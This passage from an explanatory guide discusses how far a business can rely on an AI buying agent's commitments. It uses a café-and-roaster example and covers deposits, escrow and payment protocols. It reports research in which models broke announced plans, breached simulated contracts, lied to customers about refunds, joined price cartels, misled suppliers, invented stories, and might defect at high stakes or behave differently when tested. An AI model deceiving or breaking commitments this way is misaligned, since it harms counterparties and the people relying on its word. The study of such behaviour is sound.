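| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners | Everyone splits the bill, so an expensive dish costs the others money | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Bar | Going is fun only if fewer than half the group goes | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
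| Fishing | Catching too much ruins the lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer | One player must give up a small gain or all suffer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | Each player gains by letting others pay | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama-4-Maverick had both the highest rate in the study and one of the lowest, depending on the task, so a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

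The agents had often planned to break their word. In the diners' game, nearly every time GPT-5.2 broke its word, its private plan had named a different action from the one it announced. In the volunteer game, it had planned only 4.5% of the cases in which it broke its word, and it mostly changed its choice after hearing the others. The model generated these plans as text, and they may not reflect what drove its choice. The prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

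The highest rates of broken promises look less alarming given what the agents did. In the diners' game, five players who all order the cheap dish get 3 points each, and five who all order the expensive one get 2. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, averaging 2.99 points, so they broke their word by cooperating more than they had said they would. Llama's rate reached 98.6% in the bar game, where its agents said they would go but stayed at home and scored zero each.

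A low rate isn't always reassuring either. In the first round of the diners' game, every Claude agent announced one dish and ordered the other. The rate fell to 6% in the second round because the agents had mostly stopped saying they would order the cheaper dish. They still ordered the expensive one, so the average score stayed at about 2. That kind of honesty would help the roaster a little, because an agent that says "I'll switch if I find a better price" has at least told it not to buy beans ahead.

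In groups that mixed models, Llama agents did much worse than the others. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents in the diners' game averaged 0.82 points, against 2.37 for each of the others. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, against their 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments to coordinate around, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. This explanation doesn't fit well with the all-Llama groups, whose members almost always announced one thing and did another. But if the roaster's agent takes "I will order" as settled and the café's agent means it as an opening move, the misunderstanding will hurt the roaster.

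### Whether the models broke promises

The models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did not make promises, although the titles of both studies suggest dishonesty and the papers use the words "promise" and "commitment" throughout. The researchers wrote the announcements and assigned them to the models. The prompts never used the word "promise", and the only goal they gave was to maximise the payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that departs from an assigned commitment would probably also depart from its own. That is a guess, and people, at least, tend to feel more bound by what they chose to say.

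*When Agents Lie* avoids this problem, but it asked agents to announce their "intended actions". On Owens's test, announcing a decision isn't promising, and a listener who relies on it takes a risk. The announcements weren't binding in either study. An agent that announced "cheap" while planning to order "expensive" was still misleading the others about its intentions, which is wrong in ordinary life even without a promise. In a game where everyone knows that announcements aren't binding, it may be closer to bluffing at poker.

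The results show that many models give their own announcements little weight when the instructions mention only the payoff. That is useful to the roaster, because "get the best price" is a natural instruction for a buying agent. But the 56.6% figure doesn't show that AI agents break more than half of their promises.

Explicit promises may have a better record. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports another set of games, in which a Qwen model made 143 explicit promises, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens", and broke 13.3% of them. That rate was about ten times that of any other model.

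### Breaches in simulated trade

The test by Sajja and Zimmermann is much closer to the café's situation. Two agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary English, then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production, while prices change and some of the goods spoil or go missing. Both sides have accepted the terms, so it is fair to call a violation a breach.

When the other party was cooperative, the language models breached their contracts in 16% to 90% of episodes. They breached even contracts that were easy to satisfy, so bad luck with deliveries doesn't explain the breaches. Telling the agents not to breach, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The agents then earned significantly less, as one would expect if the breaches had been profitable.

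Better contracts could also help. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies agents that draft their own contracts to make up for the lack of credible commitments between them. The agents performed poorly in asymmetric settings, where the parties' positions differ. A large café chain dealing with a small roaster would be an example.

Developers have already replaced most of the models in the two studies by Shi and colleagues, but newer models haven't become steadily more trustworthy. Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a year. According to Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". The model promised a $3.50 refund to a customer who complained about an out-of-date Snickers bar, but never sent it. Its reasoning included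 "Every dollar counts". Inc. also describes the refund offer and quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model lied to customers about refunds.

Later models have gone back and forth:

- In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, but showed none of their deceptive behaviour. It also made less money.
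- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models.
- In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) described a simulated competition in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.
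- In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own minimum price, it broke from a price-fixing scheme it should never have proposed. Bonnie's refund and the unpaid goods are much worse signs for a supplier. All of this happened in simulations, where no real customer or supplier lost money, and under instructions that rewarded profit. A café that gives its agent similar instructions should expect it to have similar incentives to break its promises.

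The roaster can therefore learn a lot by asking the café's manager how the agent is instructed to handle a cheaper offer that arrives after a deal. "Keep agreements we've made unless the supplier releases us" is a good answer, and "always find the lowest price" is a bad one. The café can then test the instruction, as it couldn't with a human buyer, by running the April decision a hundred times on a copy of the agent. The copy would get the note about 40 kg a month and the rival's £13 email, but its ordering tool would be disconnected from the real shop.

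If 97 of the runs order from the original roaster, that is better evidence than any score from a fishing game, because the test uses the same model, instructions and incentive. The result is still only a forecast, since the agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, and may be more likely to switch roasters to save £400 than to save £80. The café should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

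## Deciding how far to rely on an agent's commitment

Suppose it is late March. The roaster has asked about the café's scheduler, records and instructions, and the answers were decent but not perfect. It must now decide whether to roast the coffee for April in advance, buy the beans and leave them unroasted, or wait for an order. The café's manager must decide how much the agent may promise without her and which of its promises she should read.

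### When relying pays

Suppose the roaster can have the coffee ready on time only by roasting it before the café's order arrives, and that this means turning away another customer whose order would earn it £80. The beans cost £320 and the café would pay £600, so leaving aside the cost of roasting, the café's order would earn the roaster £280, or £200 more than the other customer's. If the café's order doesn't come, the roaster has lost the £80 and has to sell 40 kg of roasted coffee before it goes stale. It can get only £150 for the coffee, £170 less than the beans cost, so it loses £250 in all.

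Call the gain *G*, the loss *L* and the probability that the café orders *p*. On average, relying on the promise earns the roaster

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* at £200 and *L* at £250, the threshold is 250/450, or about 56%. Each time the roaster relies on the commitment, it loses an average of £25 if the chance of an order is 50%, and gains an average of £155 if the chance is 90%.

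If the café pays a £100 deposit that the roaster keeps when no order comes, the loss falls to £150 and the threshold to 43%. In a month when nobody else wants the roasting slot, the roaster could also reduce its risk by buying the beans in time to fill the order but leaving them unroasted. It could then resell them for £250 if the café doesn't order.

| What the roaster does | Gain if the order comes | Loss if it doesn't | Rely if the chance is above |
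|---|---|---|---|
| Roasts ahead and turns away the other customer | £200 | £250 | 56% |
| Does the same, with a £100 deposit | £200 | £150 | 43% |
| Only buys the beans, with no other customer waiting | £280 | £70 | 20% |

A roaster that sees a 50% chance of the agent's commitment being kept should buy the beans in a quiet month, but shouldn't turn away another customer unless it has received a deposit.

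The formula uses averages, and a small roaster might not survive a few bad months in a row. If losing £250 would leave it unable to pay the rent, it should want much more than 56%. The roaster may also have a legal claim against the café, but that reduces the loss only by what it could collect after time and fees.

A deposit can also change the probability itself. In *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, Raub (2004) studied people who voluntarily pledge a bond that they lose if they abuse someone's trust. The bond gives them less reason to cheat, compensates the other party if they do, and may reveal something about them that the other party can't observe. All three effects could help here. Switching to the rival saves the café £80 in April but costs it the £100 deposit. A café that plans to switch every month will also be reluctant to pay a deposit.

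A single £100 deposit covering both April and May would not deter the café from switching, because switching for both months saves £160. The café also paid the deposit in March, so an agent comparing prices in April may leave it out of the calculation. The stored note about the promise should therefore include what the café forfeits by switching. The café has to trust the roaster with its £100, so the two should agree in writing when the roaster will return it.

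### Estimating the probability

Taking *p* from the published test by Shi and colleagues would be a misuse of their figure. They found that models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Using that result for *p* would put the chance of an order at 43.4%, just enough to justify relying with a deposit.

Unlike the models in those games, the café could lose a supplier and perhaps a deposit. Shi and colleagues also asked each model five times about each scenario and counted its most common answer, so the figure isn't the chance of a breach on a single occasion. A model that departed from its announcement three times out of five counted the same as one that departed every time. Their scenarios covered every possible combination of announcements, including some that real players might never make.

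Experience also changes how often an agent breaks its announcements. In the repeated public goods game, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 broke nearly all of them in the first round and about 1% in the ninth. In the volunteer game, the share it broke rose from 10% to more than 30% by the fifth round.

The roaster's main problem is estimating how likely an order is to arrive, which depends only partly on the model's honesty. Tang and colleagues found that tools matter as well as the choice of model when it comes to empty commitments. The manager also matters, because he or she can order by phone if the agent fails.

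The roaster can get a better estimate from data on the café's own system. Suppose scheduled runs start and finish properly 95% of the time, and the agent orders from the original roaster in 90% of tests that include the rival's £13 offer. Multiplying the two gives about 86%. If an alert lets the manager fix half of the failures, the total rises to about 93%. These numbers are invented, but the roaster can ask the café for the real ones. It rarely needs a precise answer. Here, it should rely on the agent's commitment either way, because both 86% and 93% are far above 56%.

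If the café has no figures to offer, the roaster can use April as a trial. It buys the beans but doesn't roast them until the order arrives. If that order is on time, it can roast early for May. This works less well when the stakes suddenly rise. Three prompt orders for £600 are weak evidence that an order for £6,000 will arrive on time, because an agent may build up trust over time and then defect when the most is at stake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, calls this "last-mile betrayal".

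None of this helps if the roaster doesn't know who is behind the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that someone could use an undisclosed agent to make risky deals and back out of any that go badly. In its example, a bot books a restaurant table, and unless somebody guarantees the booking financially, the restaurant may have no recourse except against the bot's developer, if it can identify them. The roaster should ask such an agent for payment in advance.

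### What happened when agents committed real people

The café's manager can learn from the market described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office during a week in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system, and the employees didn't read or approve the deals first.

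The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. One agent had offered a day with its principal's dog, and that went ahead too.

So people will honour bargains that they neither made nor read, at least when it costs them little. These people were volunteers dealing with colleagues, the company had put up the money, and the median price across the whole experiment was $12. A café that finds it has overpaid by £500 has much more reason to try to get out of the deal. The employees also carried out the deals themselves. No agent had to remember a promise for a month and then act on it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents keep their word.

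Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. When the same item sold more than once, on average an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

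The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

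A manager whose agent talked a roaster down from £16 to £15 can't tell from the conversation whether a better agent would have got £14. To judge that, she needs an outside price, such as another roaster's quote.

Some mistakes had nothing to do with price. One participant ended up buying a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another participant's agent made up a story about having just moved house while it was arranging the day with the dog. That was harmless, but if the café's agent invented a second branch, it might win a bulk discount from the roaster as a result, and the café would have to answer for the false claim. Anthropic says in a footnote that the experiment doesn't reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

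### What to review before and after the agent commits

Reid and colleagues recommend that a business define which of its agent's actions are consequential, such as purchases above a certain value, and have a person approve those before they happen. For promises, value alone is a poor trigger. A limit of £700 a month would allow the agent to promise £600 a month for ten years, or to make the same promise to five roasters. The manager should also require approval when:

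- the promise lasts longer than a set period;
- the total the agent has already promised, to all suppliers, passes a set amount; or
- the promise restricts the café in some other way, such as by ruling out other suppliers.

The agent's software should also recheck its limits immediately before sending an acceptance. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the company can't reverse the deal itself and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

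Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents write out the terms in a fixed format before either one commits. In the café's case, a line reading "40 kg on 1 April, 1 May and 1 June" would settle whether "until June" includes June. The manager could also read that line in ten seconds, and she is more likely to read it than the whole chat.

After the agents agree, a clearance period gives people time to step in before the deal becomes final. If the café and the roaster agree on 24 hours, the café's manager can use that time to compare the price with an outside quote, check stock, and make sure the agent has recorded the promise and scheduled the order. The roaster shouldn't buy beans until the period ends, because the café can withdraw before then.

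All this takes time, and the café probably wanted an agent to save time. The manager could reasonably let small repeat orders through without approval and read a sample of them afterwards. If she finds a promise that the agent shouldn't have made, she should tell the roaster the same day. Whether the café can still get out of the deal depends on what authority the agent had or appeared to have, but there will nearly always be less to argue about if the roaster hears before spending any money.

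### What each kind of security protects against

Some safeguards stop the agent from promising too much, some compensate the roaster when a promise fails, and others prove what the two sides agreed. A business can easily buy one kind when it needs another.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The agent spends more than the café can afford | Bad deals below the limit; a private limit may not free the café from a deal |
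| Human confirmation | The agent makes a promise that nobody at the café wanted | The manager approves without reading; the order fails later |
| Escrow | The café doesn't pay, or pays for coffee that never comes | Months that nobody has funded; errors or fraud by whoever confirms delivery |
| Deposit | The roaster bears the whole loss when no order comes | Any loss above the deposit |
| Signed payment mandate | The agent makes a purchase that the café didn't authorise | The agent never makes the purchase at all |
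| Legal Context Protocol | The two sides disagree about what the terms were | Whether the terms are sensible and whether anyone performs them |

In escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. If the café puts £600 into escrow in March, the roaster can roast April's coffee knowing that the money is there. The roaster has no such assurance for May unless the café funds May as well, and a café that has to tie up several months' money in advance may prefer to buy elsewhere.

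Someone also has to decide whether the roaster has delivered. In some systems, another AI agent inspects the work and releases the money. *SoK* (2026), a study of security in commerce between agents, notes that the two parties then need to trust each other less but have to trust this evaluator more. A dishonest seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, or flood the pool with evaluators it controls. For 40 kg of coffee, a courier's signature is probably enough. The risk is greater for work that is hard to inspect, such as a market report.

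*Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that escrow, collateral and insurance have long limited people's losses, even though they don't prevent failures. It finds that commerce between agents still lacks a standard way of settling jobs. The paper proposes one that specifies when a system locks or releases money, how a party files a claim, and who gets reimbursed. Until businesses adopt something like it, the café and the roaster will have to write these rules themselves.

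### Signed payment mandates

Existing payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy". When an agent pays instead, the seller needs a way to tell whether anyone authorised the purchase. AP2, a payments protocol that Google Cloud announced, uses payment mandates for this, which are digitally signed permissions to pay.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the manager can approve each final order herself or set conditions in advance. If she sets conditions, April's order would work roughly like this:

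1. The manager reads the conditions on a screen that no language model controls, and signs them. They might allow one purchase from this roaster, of up to £600, before 2 April.
2. On 1 April the agent puts together an order, and the roaster's system returns a signed copy of it.
3. The agent signs the purchase with its own digital key and sends it with the manager's signed conditions.
4. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, checks that the order meets the conditions. The payment companies run similar checks.
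5. Both the roaster's system and the payment processor issue signed receipts.

If the café later denies having authorised the purchase, the mandates and receipts are good evidence that it did. The protocol also stops an agent from using one permission for several purchases, because the agent can present the permission again only if the seller has rejected the first attempt.

The roaster, however, is worried that no order will come, and a mandate doesn't prevent that, because the manager's signature *allows* the agent to buy coffee but doesn't oblige it to. The seller also receives the signed conditions together with a finished order, so the roaster would see April's mandate on 1 April, too late to help it decide whether to roast. AP2 recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows, which is sensible for security but makes them a poor substitute for a promise that runs until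 June.

### The Legal Context Protocol

Payment records show that money moved, but not what the parties agreed about late deliveries or which country's law applies. The American Arbitration Association, which handles disputes outside the courts, launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to fill this gap. Its *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an agent retrieves the terms before it commits and checks them against a "fingerprint", a short code that software calculates from the document and that changes if even a comma is changed. The system records the fingerprint with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can show that its copy is unaltered by recalculating the code and comparing it with the recorded one.

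The Association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". The protocol would preserve an order for 400 kg unchanged even if the correct amount was 40 kg.

A seller can also adopt the standard without getting this proof. A draft of the specification, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, only requires a business to publish a small file with the address of its terms, and the fingerprint is optional. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Level 1*, which describes the simplest version, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead with the transaction has accepted them. A court might disagree, but the café's manager should still have the agent flag unusual terms, such as automatic renewal, before proceeding. The roaster should make sure its own system records the fingerprint.

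The protocol ties the terms to a payment, so it is of little use in March, when the café has promised to buy coffee but hasn't paid for any. A deposit could solve this. If the café pays £100 in March, that payment can include the fingerprint of a document covering every order until June.

Neither protocol is essential for a deal worth £600 a month. The roaster would get most of what it needs from a deposit and an email in which the manager confirms the terms. According to the Legal Context Protocol's own draft, the right choice among dispute resolution, escrow, reputation and similar measures depends on the value of the transaction, how far the parties trust each other, and what it costs to get a remedy. The protocols make more sense for a business whose agents close thousands of deals a day with strangers.

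### A checklist for reading an agent's "I will"

1. **Decide what the sentence is.** If it might be a forecast, or an announcement of what the agent is about to do, ask: "Is that a firm commitment or your current plan?"
2. **Find out who stands behind it.** Get the name of a person or business, and confirm it through contact details that didn't come from the agent. If there is nobody, take payment in advance or walk away.
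3. **Check that the agent may promise this much.** Ask the business about limits on amount and duration, and whether it can still cancel.
4. **Get the terms in writing.** They should include dates, quantities, the price, and who may change or cancel the deal.
5. **Ask what will carry it out.** Look for a scheduled order with a reference number, and for a person who will get an alert if it fails.
6. **Ask what happens if a better offer turns up.** An agent with instructions to find the lowest price every month has given you a forecast at best.
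7. **Work out your threshold.** Divide what you would lose by the sum of what you would gain and what you would lose, and compare the result with a cautious estimate of the chance of performance.
8. **If the chance is too low, change the deal.** Ask for a deposit or escrow, or commit less of your own money until the first order arrives.
9. **Set a date to check.** Choose one that leaves time to ring the business before you spend anything you can't get back.
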